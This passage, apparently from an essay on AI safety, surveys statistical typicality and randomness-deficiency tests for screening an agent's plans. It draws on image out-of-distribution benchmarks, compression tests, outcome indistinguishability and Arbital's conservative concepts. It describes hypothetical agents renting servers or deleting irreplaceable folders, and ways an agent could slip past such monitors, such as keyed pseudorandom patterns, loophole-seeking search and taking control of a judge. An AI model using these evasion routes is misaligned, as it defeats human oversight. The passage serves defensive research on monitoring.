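Suppose ordinary plans that edit more files also run more tests, and both features follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. One plan is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features. A second plan is 1.5 standard deviations above average on edits and 1.5 below on tests, so it makes a large change with little testing. Any sensible pair of separate limits on edits and tests accepts both plans, because 13% of ordinary plans are at least that far from average on a given feature.

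A joint test takes the correlation ρ into account. If u and v are the two features in standard deviations from their averages, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2 = \frac{u^2 - 2\rho uv + v^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

and the chance that an ordinary plan exceeds a given distance is $e^{-d^2/2}$. For the first plan, d² is 2.4, and 31% of ordinary plans are at least as far out. For the second, it is 45, and the share is about 1 in 6 billion. A joint limit with a 1% false alarm rate would be at 9.2.

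The joint limit is looser in one direction than separate limits with the same 1% budget. A plan that is 2.9 standard deviations above average on both features has a d² of 8.9, so it passes the joint limit but would fail the separate ones. If a huge number of edits is dangerous no matter how many tests are run, the designer should also keep a separate limit on edits.

Joint tests get harder to build as features are added. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 correlations to estimate. With only 1,000 reference plans, the table of correlations has no inverse, so the distance isn't defined without further assumptions. The formula also only suits features that jointly follow a bell curve. For other distributions, a designer could divide each feature into ten ranges and count the plans in every combination, but ten features already give 10 billion combinations. Smoothing also requires many plans,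 because the error of a kernel density estimate (roughly, a smoothed histogram) shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, ten features need about 400,000 plans to match the accuracy of 100 plans for one feature.

A designer can also combine the features in different ways. With 1,000 independent features and a 1% false alarm rate, one test could use the largest deviation and another the sum of the squared deviations. If a single feature is 8 standard deviations out, the first test always rejects the plan, but the second rejects it only about 16% of the time, because ordinary variation in the other 999 features hides the anomaly. If every feature is off by half a standard deviation, the first test rejects about 4% of such plans and the second more than 99%. A designer who fears both one large anomaly and many small ones can run both tests and split the 1% false alarm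 rate between them.

### Why unfamiliar photographs looked probable

Most of the evidence comparing surprisal with richer statistics comes from images. Researchers train a generative model on one collection of pictures, then check whether a score computed from the model separates new pictures of the same kind from pictures of another kind.

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random strange picture gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. A perfect score gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the score tends to rank the two kinds the wrong way round. A score with a good AUROC can still make a mediocre constraint. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only half of the strange pictures at a 1% false alarm rate, and an AUROC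 of 0.83 means catching about a sixth.

The field's standard puzzle involves two collections of small colour pictures: CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and SVHN, which has house numbers from Google Street View. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood (probability density, so lower surprisal) to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself, but never generated pictures that looked like house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the house numbers were like the all-heads sequence, individually probable but outside the typical set.

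Their test compares a batch's average surprisal with the model's entropy, which they estimated by averaging surprisal over the training pictures. They set the limit on the gap by drawing many random batches of held-out familiar pictures and choosing a value that 99% of those batches stayed within. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches.

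The test failed where the surprisals of the two collections overlapped. With the same model, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more kinds of object, even when each batch contained 150 pictures. For a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the average surprisal of the CIFAR pictures was closer to the entropy than that of new faces, so no band could have rejected the CIFAR pictures without also rejecting faces.

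Larger batches help because variation between individual pictures averages out. A constraint that judges one plan at a time doesn't have this advantage, but someone reviewing an agent's last ten plans together would have it.

### Looking for leftover patterns

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested single pictures. Their models predict each colour value in a picture from the values before it. Subtracting the predictions leaves a sequence of errors, which should be uncorrelated if the picture is familiar. In a strange picture, the model misses some of the structure, so patterns remain in the errors. The autocorrelation test measures how strongly each error predicts the one l places later, for several lags l, and combines the results as

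$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

where d is the number of values in the picture and ρ̂ is the measured correlation at each lag. The table gives the AUROC for this test, for likelihood alone and for a two-sided likelihood band, all computed from the same type of model.

| Familiar pictures | Strange pictures | Likelihood | Likelihood band | Autocorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
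| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The band fixed the worst failures of likelihood but did worse than likelihood on CIFAR-10 against faces. The autocorrelation test did better than the band in every row except the last, where it scored 0.62 and the band scored 0.93. That low score depended on the model as well as the test, since the autocorrelation test scored 0.99 on the same pair with each of the three other models that Wang and colleagues tried.

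They also constructed an outlier that a test of surprisal cannot detect. Suppose familiar items are sequences of independent draws from a standard bell curve. The outlier is a single pair of numbers, picked at random from a circle of radius √2 and repeated to the end of the sequence. For this kind of noise, surprisal depends only on the sum of the squares. The outlier's squares average exactly 1, the expected value for genuine draws, so its surprisal exactly equals the entropy. But every number after the second equals the one two places earlier. In a sequence as long as a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, a test over ten lags gives a Q above 3,000, compared with about 10 for genuine noise.

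The same idea would catch the agent that rented a server at every fourth step. Even if the designer checks 20 different spacings, the agent has too many rentals four steps apart for chance to explain. So the designer only has to suspect that rentals might be regular, without guessing the spacing.

Wang and colleagues were cautious about their good results because a very simple model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the same test. Such a model cannot recognize objects, so the benchmark mostly measures texture. When they used CIFAR-100 pictures of unrelated objects as the strange set, to keep the textures similar, no test based on the original type of model scored above 0.61. Autocorrelation worked better with another type of model (0.80 to 0.84), but it had no consistent advantage on artificial pictures with subtler differences.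 They concluded that it may be best to design tests for a particular problem, using prior knowledge of likely outliers.

### Density of states estimation

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined several statistics. In physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a value of some quantity, such as energy. The equivalent for plans is the probability P(f = v) that a feature f takes the value v. The method, DoSE, works as follows:

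1. Train a generative model on familiar data, keeping some data back.
2. Compute several statistics $T_1, \dots, T_m$ for every training item.
3. Estimate how common each value of each statistic is, giving a density $q_j$ for each.
4. Score an item by adding the logarithms of those densities, $\sum_j \log q_j(T_j(x))$. A low total means that its statistics are unusual.
5. Check that training data and held-out data get similar scores, in case the model has memorised its training data.
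6. Choose how much held-out data to reject, and set the limit accordingly.

Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. Even if they aren't, step 6 still sets the false alarm rate correctly, because it measures the final score on held-out data. A second version instead fits one boundary around all the statistics jointly, using a one-class support vector machine, which encloses most of the familiar points.

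| Familiar pictures | Strange pictures | Likelihood | Likelihood band | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, joint boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |

Nalisnick and colleagues could not solve the case in the third row and blamed a fundamental limitation of generative models. Morningstar and colleagues found a simpler cause. Glow turns a picture into noise by a reversible calculation, and its log-likelihood is the log-probability of the noise plus a correction for how much the calculation stretches or squeezes space. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, both terms are unusual, but they offset each other. The thirty server rentals passed because their low variety similarly cancelled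 their high divergence from the base. Testing the two terms separately detects the pictures, and the joint boundary works even better.

The last row is barely better than guessing. The three statistics come from a model of pixels, and the two collections have similar pixels.

Morningstar and colleagues also tested the effect of useless statistics by adding random numbers with the same distribution for familiar and strange pictures. The familiar pictures were of clothes and the strange ones of handwritten digits, a pair that earlier work had found hard but on which DoSE scored an AUROC of 0.998. Adding 10,000 random numbers lowered the AUROC by only 1%, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04. They took this as a sign that the statistics may not need careful choosing. But 300,000 random numbers give the total score a standard deviation of about 560 bits, so most of the strange pictures must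 already have scored hundreds of bits worse than the familiar ones. That much noise would hide a plan with one moderately suspicious feature. Misleading statistics, on which strange pictures always looked perfectly typical, did harm in much smaller numbers. About 20 noticeably hurt the joint version, and about 100 hurt the version with separate densities.

### Better statistics from learned representations

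According to *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), DoSE's weakness is that "it does not identify which statistics are informative". Forte doesn't identify them automatically either. It uses statistics that its designers expected to reflect what a picture shows rather than its texture and background.

Three large pretrained networks each convert a picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. Forte then compares each new picture with its nearest neighbours among the reference pictures and computes four statistics. The first records whether the new picture is as close to some reference picture as that reference picture's own neighbours are, and the second counts the reference pictures for which this is true. The other two reverse the comparison, using the distances between new pictures to decide what counts as close. Forte then uses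 DoSE's method to estimate how common each combination of values is.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar pictures and CIFAR-100 as the strange ones, the AUROC was 0.569 for DoSE and about 0.97 for Forte. To catch 95% of the strange pictures, DoSE had to reject 92% of the familiar ones, while the best version of Forte had to reject 9%. This is by far the largest improvement in these experiments, and it came from changing what the statistics describe. Part of it reflects an unequal comparison, since Forte's networks were trained on enormous collections of other pictures and DoSE's model was trained only on CIFAR-10. Two of Forte's four statistics also require a batch of new pictures, so Forte isn't strictly a test of one item at a time.

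For plans, the counterpart would be a representation that puts plans with similar consequences close together. Grouping them by wording would have the same problem as using pixels.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The older tests are still common points of comparison. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes the likelihood band and DoSE in a benchmark on brain recordings, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses the band on single pictures to evaluate a new image model. But the tests' scores don't always carry over to newer models. Bomatter and colleagues reran the tests with flow matching, a newer way to train models that turn noise into pictures, and compared them with their own method, SITN.

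| Familiar pictures | Strange pictures | Likelihood | Likelihood band | DoSE | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 against faces, DoSE's AUROC fell from 0.976 in the original experiments to 0.432, which is worse than guessing. The two experiments used different models, and the way the pictures were prepared may also have mattered. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger face pictures to match CIFAR-10, because enlarging the smaller pictures makes them blurry and easy to spot. They report that another method's AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging the smaller pictures to shrinking the larger ones.

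SITN runs the model backwards to turn a picture into noise. For a familiar picture, the noise should look like thousands of independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic checks the shape of the curve and another checks for repeating patterns, much as Wang and colleagues did. The score is the higher of the two percentile ranks. Combining the same two statistics by adding their log-densities, in the style of DoSE, lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.946 to 0.915. The two statistics also complement each other, since the first was more sensitive to changes in brightness and the second to motion blur.

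The pictures that the likelihood band ranked as strangest were mostly genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. A lower limit on surprisal may likewise reject plans that are unusual only because they are simple. SITN doesn't favour or penalise simplicity in general, though it also wrongly flagged some pictures with large plain areas.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that nearly all of these methods reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method instead keeps the responses of many parts of the model and uses them to test batches. This preserves more information but brings back the difficulty of estimating a joint distribution over many features.

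Extra detail can make a typicality test worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that typicality has much the same faults as density, giving the example of a model that tracks individual dog breeds. Because the probability is spread over so many breeds, the model may treat any dog as 100 times stranger than any cat. Breed is too detailed a description for spotting things that aren't pets. Recording the data centre for each server rental distorted surprisal in the same way.

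One reason plans may be an easier case than pictures is that a list of plan features is a table with a modest number of columns. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) implies that strange items seldom get higher likelihoods than familiar ones in tabular data. A joint density over ten well-chosen features might therefore work better than the results on pixels suggest.

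The recent work closest to plans is on text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) adapted Forte to screen prompts for language models, using about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It used four neighbour statistics for each of three text encoders, giving 12 features. The paper also illustrates the value of joint limits. Plain distance from the average safe text separated toxic from safe text with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations, reached 0.944.

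The full method caught 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, while rejecting 2% of safe prompts. The best competing filter had to reject 52% of safe prompts to catch as many. However, the safe prompts were instructions to chatbots, so the method may partly have learned to tell instructions from social media posts. It did much worse on XSTest, where unsafe requests are phrased as short, plain questions. Its AUROC was 0.58 or 0.68, depending on the version, while several filters trained on harmful examples scored around 0.8. A dangerous plan written in the usual format for its task would resemble the XSTest questions more than the offensive posts.

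## Tests that cover features nobody has named

Each test so far began with a list of statistics that somebody chose, and a dangerous plan can look ordinary on all of them. Requiring a plan to be typical in every respect, including those nobody has named, would be safer, but no plan can meet that requirement if it is taken literally.

A plan with a surprisal of 140 bits has the feature of being that plan, and a random plan has this feature with probability $2^{-140}$. Every plan in the base, however ordinary, has a feature like this, with a probability set by its own surprisal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the same argument for infinite sequences of coin tosses. If you remove any single sequence, the rest still have a total probability of one, so no sequence belongs to every set of probability one.

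Laplace came close to an answer two centuries ago, in a passage that *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) quotes. He thought that people sort outcomes into classes, though he didn't say which classes should count. In his account, 100 heads in a row seem extraordinary because very few sequences belong to the class with an obvious order, while drawing ball number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbered balls seems ordinary because nobody puts that number in a class of its own.

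### Von Mises, Ville and Martin-Löf

In 1919, Richard von Mises proposed that an endless sequence of coin tosses counts as random if the share of heads settles down to a limit, and if any subsequence picked out by a selection rule has the same limit. The selection rule must determine whether to include each toss before its outcome is known, so no system for choosing when to bet should help a gambler. Strict alternation of heads and tails fails this test, because the rule "take every second toss" can pick out only heads.

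If every selection rule counts, no sequence of tosses can meet the definition, because one of the rules picks exactly the tosses that came up heads. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that the problem disappears for any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940, Alonzo Church suggested using the rules that a computer could carry out.

Jean Ville had already found a deeper fault in 1939. He showed that for any such list of rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though heads never take the lead over tails. With a fair coin, heads will eventually take the lead with probability one. The construction is simple for a short list. With three selection rules, there are eight possible combinations of rules that would include the next toss, counting the case where none do. The tosses assigned to each combination alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. Half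 the tosses each rule selects are therefore heads, but heads never get ahead because tails come first in every alternating sequence.

The equivalent in a plan would be an agent's spending that averages out correctly but never falls below the expected running total. Frequency checks miss this pattern, whatever rule they use to select which steps to count. One could add a check for it, and then another for the next pattern that turns up, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that approach as unpromising.

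In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) considered all the tests that a computer could carry out. His tests have numbered levels of strictness. At level m, a test may reject at most a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the sequences of any given length, and some program must be able to list the ones it rejects. A simple example, from a survey called *Randomness*, looks only at the odd-numbered coin tosses and counts the heads before the first tail. A fair coin gives a count of at least m with probability $2^{-m}$.

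There are only as many tests as there are programs, so Martin-Löf could number them. His universal test rejects a sequence at level m if, for any i, test number i rejects it at level m + i. The total share it rejects is at most

$$2^{-(m+1)} + 2^{-(m+2)} + 2^{-(m+3)} + \dots = 2^{-m}$$

so it is a valid test itself. Whatever test i rejects, the universal test also rejects, at a level only i lower. This is the same device as dividing a false alarm rate among 1,000 features, except that the list never ends and the shares keep halving.

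Martin-Löf also proved that the level at which the universal test rejects a sequence equals, up to a constant, the number of bits by which a program can shorten the sequence. A test for every computable regularity is therefore a test of whether the sequence has a short description. He extended his definition of randomness to any distribution that a computer can calculate. Mathematicians have since shown that many theorems about "almost all" outcomes hold for every outcome that is random in his sense. *Typical = random* (2023) reviews examples from probability theory and physics.

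### Randomness deficiency

For a plan x and a base distribution P, let K(x|P) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when the program can look things up in P. The programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Switching to a different general-purpose language changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for every plan. The randomness deficiency of x is

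$$d(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x\mid P)$$

The first term is the plan's surprisal, which is roughly the length of its description in the most efficient code for plans from the base. The deficiency is the number of bits saved by using a description tailored to the plan instead of this code. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Gács (2021) calls a closely related quantity the extent of justified suspicion against the hypothesis that the outcome came from P.

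Large deficiencies are rare under the base. To prove this, imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length l comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. Since no program is the beginning of another, at most one can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most one. Keeping only the shortest program for each plan gives

$$\sum_x 2^{-K(x\mid P)} \le 1$$

If a plan has a deficiency of at least k, then by definition $P(x) \le 2^{-k}\,2^{-K(x\mid P)}$. Adding this up over all such plans gives

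$$P(d \ge k) \;\le\; 2^{-k}\sum_x 2^{-K(x\mid P)} \;\le\; 2^{-k}$$

A limit of 20 bits therefore has a false alarm rate below one in a million, whatever the base is.

Rare features force the deficiency up if they are simple. Let A be the set of plans with some feature, and suppose that P(A) is at most $2^{-k}$ and that a program of L bits can decide whether a plan is in A. To keep the proof short, assume a finite number of plans. Anyone can then describe a plan x in A as follows:

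1. Use the L-bit program to list every plan in A.
2. Divide the probability of each listed plan by P(A), so that the probabilities add up to one. The plan x now has a probability of at least $2^k P(x)$.
3. Build an efficient code for the listed plans. The code word for x has at most $-\log_2 P(x) - k + 1$ bits.
4. Write down the L-bit program and then the code word.

A decoder of fixed length can turn this back into the plan. If c covers the decoder and the extra bit, then $K(x\mid P) \le L - \log_2 P(x) - k + c$, and so

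$$d(x) \ge k - L - c$$

A run of 100 heads from a fair coin has a surprisal of 100 bits. If "print heads every time" takes 20 bits, the deficiency is 80 bits, and the chance of a deficiency at least that large is less than 1 in $10^{24}$. For a jumbled sequence with 52 heads, stating the number of heads takes 6.7 bits and stating which of the possible arrangements occurred takes another 96.2. The total is 102.9 bits, more than the 100 needed to copy out the sequence. With 70 heads in no particular order, the same method takes 91.3 bits, which is 8.7 fewer than copying, not counting the bits needed for the decoder.

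*Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (Shen, 2009) states the resulting rule for ordinary statistics, which is to reject a hypothesis after observing a simple event that the hypothesis makes very improbable. "The first toss is a tail" is simple, but it doesn't justify rejecting the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because a fair coin gives a tail half the time.

### Which features it catches

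Gács credits Leonid Levin with an example of a pattern that nobody would have thought to test for. Over 30 successive elections, the last digit of the ruling party's vote share in every second election follows the digits of π. Fifteen such digits carry about 50 bits of surprisal, and a fairly short program can calculate π, so the deficiency is about 50 bits minus the length of that program. An auditor using the universal test would not need to think of π beforehand.

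The plans in the server examples also have features that the test could detect. The plan with 50 file reads and 30 rentals had a surprisal of 140 bits. Stating how many times each kind of step occurs takes 16.5 bits, and stating the order of the steps takes 72.9, so the deficiency is about 51 bits minus the constant. In another plan, the agent rented a server at every fourth step from step 44 to the end. The chance that a random plan has rentals at exactly those steps is about $2^{-43.5}$. Stating the starting point and the gap takes about 10 bits, which leaves 33 bits minus the number needed to say "evenly spaced rentals".

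A limit on deficiency can also replace both the upper and lower limits of a surprisal band. A surprisal far outside the usual range is a simple, rare feature, so it produces a large deficiency. For example, the run of 1,600 heads from the unfair coin had a surprisal of 664 bits, well below the entropy. The run has a very short description, so its deficiency is more than 600 bits.

But the constants are a serious problem for short plans. In an ordinary programming language, the decoder and the description of a feature might take 100 bits or more, which would cancel the savings in both server examples. Gács points out that for any sequence, someone could design a valid language in which its description has length zero. The guarantees become useful when a plan has thousands of bits of surprisal and the feature affects many steps.

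Some features have long descriptions, and the test may miss these however long the plan is. Suppose an agent normally deletes eight of 1,024 folders at random, and one day it deletes the eight that contain the only copies of the company's contracts. The chance of picking those eight is about $2^{-65}$, a surprisal of about 65 bits. Specifying them also takes about 65 bits, so the deficiency is about zero.

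Giving the test background knowledge solves this. If its programs can look things up in a list B of irreplaceable folders, "all the folders in B" takes only a few bits to describe, and the deficiency rises to nearly 65. In the formula, K(x|P,B) replaces K(x|P). The proof about false alarms still holds, provided that nobody chooses B after seeing the plan. Extra background can lower the deficiency by at most a constant, and may raise it a lot.

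For effects, the right background information is a model of the world. The clean-up plan that touched 37 machines differed from a harmless plan by one word, the name of a group of servers. That word looks ordinary unless the test can look up which servers are in the group. With a map of the network, "touches more than 30 machines" becomes a short description. A designer who no longer has to list the features still has to supply the information that makes the dangerous ones simple to describe.

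A universal test also needs a suitable base. One possible base for the broom is a simplicity weighting, under which a plan's surprisal is about equal to K. Every plan then has a deficiency of about zero, so the test cannot identify any plan as atypical. Gács notes that every outcome counts as random with respect to this distribution.

On the other hand, if the base leaves out a harmless regularity, the test will reject plans that have it. If the base treats the order of 20 files as random and an agent processes them alphabetically, the order has a surprisal of 61 bits but a very short description, so the test rejects the plan. Real agents often work alphabetically, so this rejection shows that the base is a poor model of ordinary plans.

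### A compressor can only show that a plan is atypical

No program can calculate K for every plan. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then search for the first plan whose K exceeds a million bits and print it. That program would describe the plan in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the plan having no description that short.

But we can find upper limits on K. If a lossless compressor shrinks a plan x to C(x) bits, K(x) is at most C(x) plus the fixed length of the decompressor. If the plan's surprisal is much larger than C(x), the plan is atypical. Otherwise, the plan may be typical, or it may have a pattern that the compressor can't use. A longer search might find a shorter description, and there is no general way to know when to stop.

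This limitation matters in practice because hidden patterns are easy to make. Suppose an agent uses a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit key to choose among 16 data centres 1,000 times, which gives 4,000 bits of surprisal. A short program and the key reproduce the whole list, so the true deficiency is probably well over 3,000 bits. But if the generator is good, no practical test can distinguish its choices from truly random ones.

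The false alarm guarantee survives the switch to a real compressor. The proof used only the fact that no description is the beginning of another, so for any compressor with that property,

$$P\big(-\log_2 P(x) - C(x) \ge k\big) \le 2^{-k}$$

A designer can also try 1,000 compressors and keep the shortest result, as long as C(x) includes the 10 bits needed to identify the compressor used. The same bound holds if the designer replaces the compressor with a second probability distribution Q, fixed in advance, and C(x) with the plan's surprisal under Q. The test is then a likelihood ratio between two models. A large language model with access to the network map could supply Q, and would presumably detect many patterns that a file compressor can't.

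### Compression tests on real data

In *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017), Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton built a practical version of such a test to look for "unknown unknowns" in large datasets. They call a sequence atypical if encoding it by itself takes fewer bits than encoding it with the best code for typical sequences.

The test needs both code lengths. The length under the typical code is just surprisal, which for a fair coin is the same for every sequence of a given length. The sequence's own code length isn't enough either, because a coin that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time produce sequences that compress equally well. If one of those coins is the typical one, the difference between a sequence's two code lengths can distinguish them.

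They also insist on counting everything a decoder would need, including a signal that a special code follows, the length of the sequence and any parameters. Leaving these out would make it far too easy to find a "short" description of anything. For a sequence of l tosses with a share $\hat p$ of heads, from a coin that should land heads with probability p, the rule comes to

$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p) > \frac{\tau + \tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 l}{l}$$

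where D is the KL divergence and τ sets the strictness. For a fair coin, they prove that the false alarm rate is at most $2^{1-\tau}\,l^{-3/2}$. With 100 tosses and a τ of 5, the rule rejects sequences with at least 73 heads or at most 27, and fewer than one genuine sequence in 16,000 fails.

The allowed divergence per toss shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so the rule avoids the fault of a surprisal band of fixed width. The rule also applies to stretches within a longer sequence, and puts short stretches that deviate a lot on the same scale as long stretches that deviate a little. The ten server rentals in a row, for example, have a divergence of 3 bits per step, or 30 bits in total. The rule would flag them for any τ up to about 25 and show a reviewer which steps to look at.

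Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, applied the idea to the puzzle of why pictures of house numbers looked too probable. They found that image models gave higher likelihoods to simpler pictures of almost any kind. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. When they averaged the colours in pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood kept rising.

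The score is a picture's surprisal minus its size after lossless compression, so it estimates the randomness deficiency. The table gives the AUROC for two types of model trained on CIFAR-10, with and without subtracting the compressed size.

| Strange pictures | Glow, likelihood | Glow, with subtraction | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, with subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
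| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The subtraction works very well on pictures that are strange because they are simple. It helps much less with CIFAR-100, and it made one of the models worse with TinyImageNet. The theory predicts this for a compressor without background knowledge. A picture compressor can exploit a plain backdrop, but it can't describe an unfamiliar animal more briefly than a familiar one. Forte's pretrained networks supply background knowledge, which helps to explain its much better results on CIFAR-100.

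With Glow, even new CIFAR-10 pictures looked slightly strange compared with the training pictures (the AUROC was 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal). A designer should therefore set the limit using plans that the base model hasn't trained on. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extended the correction to diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step, and reported results comparable to the best methods based on generative models.

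An ordinary file compressor would be good at detecting loops and copied text in written plans, but nearly useless for detecting an unusual effect.

### Indistinguishability for a fixed class of tests

Another way to avoid both the list of features and the uncomputable K is to limit how much computing power a test may use. The designer chooses a class of tests, such as all those that a circuit of a certain size can carry out, and requires that none of them can tell the system's plans from ordinary ones. For a planner with output distribution Q, this means

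$$\big|\Pr_{x\sim Q}[A(x)=1] - \Pr_{x\sim P}[A(x)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test A in the class. If some test in the class recognises a certain kind of damage, then the planner causes that damage at most ε more often than the base does. Nobody needs to know which test it is.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops this kind of definition for predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Each test takes a patient and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies the definition if no test in the class accepts the two kinds of pair at rates that differ by more than ε. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how much data it takes to learn such a predictor.

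A typicality constraint could use this directly, with plans in place of patients and damage in place of death, because limiting a plan's effects requires a model that predicts them. Dwork and colleagues build the predictor through repeated audits. An auditor looks for a test that can distinguish the predictions from real outcomes, the designer corrects the predictor in the direction the test reveals, and they repeat this until no test in the class succeeds. If each test is a circuit of size $s$, a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

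That makes rare disasters hard to cover. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million touches more than 30 machines. With an ε of 0.01, the predictor could be completely wrong about those plans and still pass. Getting ε below one in a million raises $1/\varepsilon^2$ above $10^{12}$.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for a test. It may use only the outcomes, use the predictions too, also query the predictor about other cases, or also read the predictor's code. Queries make the tests much stronger. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, in some situations no efficient predictor can pass a certain class of efficient tests that make queries. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a system rather than just study its past predictions. Someone checking a damage predictor would similarly want to query it about variants of the proposed plan.

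They also warn that a predictor can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about how the world works. The guarantee is an average over the population that supplied the cases, so it doesn't carry over to a plan that a search has picked out from that population.

### Burritos and conservative plans

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the same hope from the perspective of AI alignment. Suppose someone wants an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and shows it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably has no condition about poison. The designer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then use ricin. If the designer also adds an example with ricin, the AI could still use radioactive iodine.

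Arbital's alternative is to look for a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible. If the accepted examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and 4, 14 and 28 are rejected, "odd numbers" fits but also accepts −1 and astronomically large numbers. "Primes between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. None of the good burritos contains poison, so a narrow enough rule might exclude every poison without anyone listing the poisons.

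Conservative planning extends the typicality constraint to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a nanomachine that assembles burritos, because people usually make burritos by cooking. In a video game where the human players all walk, it would carry a box across the room on foot even if it could fly. Arbital adds that the constraint should apply to the burrito itself rather than to pictures of it, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

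Randomness deficiency makes the hope more precise. *Algorithmic Chaos* defines the deficiency of an item x in a finite set S as $\log_2|S| - K(x\mid S)$. If this is small, x has every simple property that nearly all members of S have. So if S is the set of ordinary burritos, and nearly all of them are free of poison, a burrito with a small deficiency is also free of poison, as long as "free of poison" is simple to describe. It isn't simple for a test without any chemistry, because each toxin is a complicated molecule, but a test that can consult a toxicology handbook can use the short description "contains something that the handbook lists as deadly". That description covers all three poisons, though a poison missing from the handbook could still get through.

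The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that conservatism needed separate work. He argued that if there is a reliable way to judge a burrito, an AI rewarded by the judge will learn to make things that are definitely burritos. The judge might only have to be modestly more powerful than the AI. If it evaluated 1% of the burritos, for example, it could spend 50 times as many resources on each one as the AI did. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't take control of and that could detect poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano expected that a judge with enough advantages could win, but called this the biggest open problem in his approach.

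Arbital raises a different concern, that a powerful search may look for loopholes in whatever definition of "conservative" it is given. One suggested defence is to define a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative plan with the special property the search was looking for. Arbital notes that this could lead to strange problems, because any event is special if the AI planned it.

### Why the best plan fails a universal test

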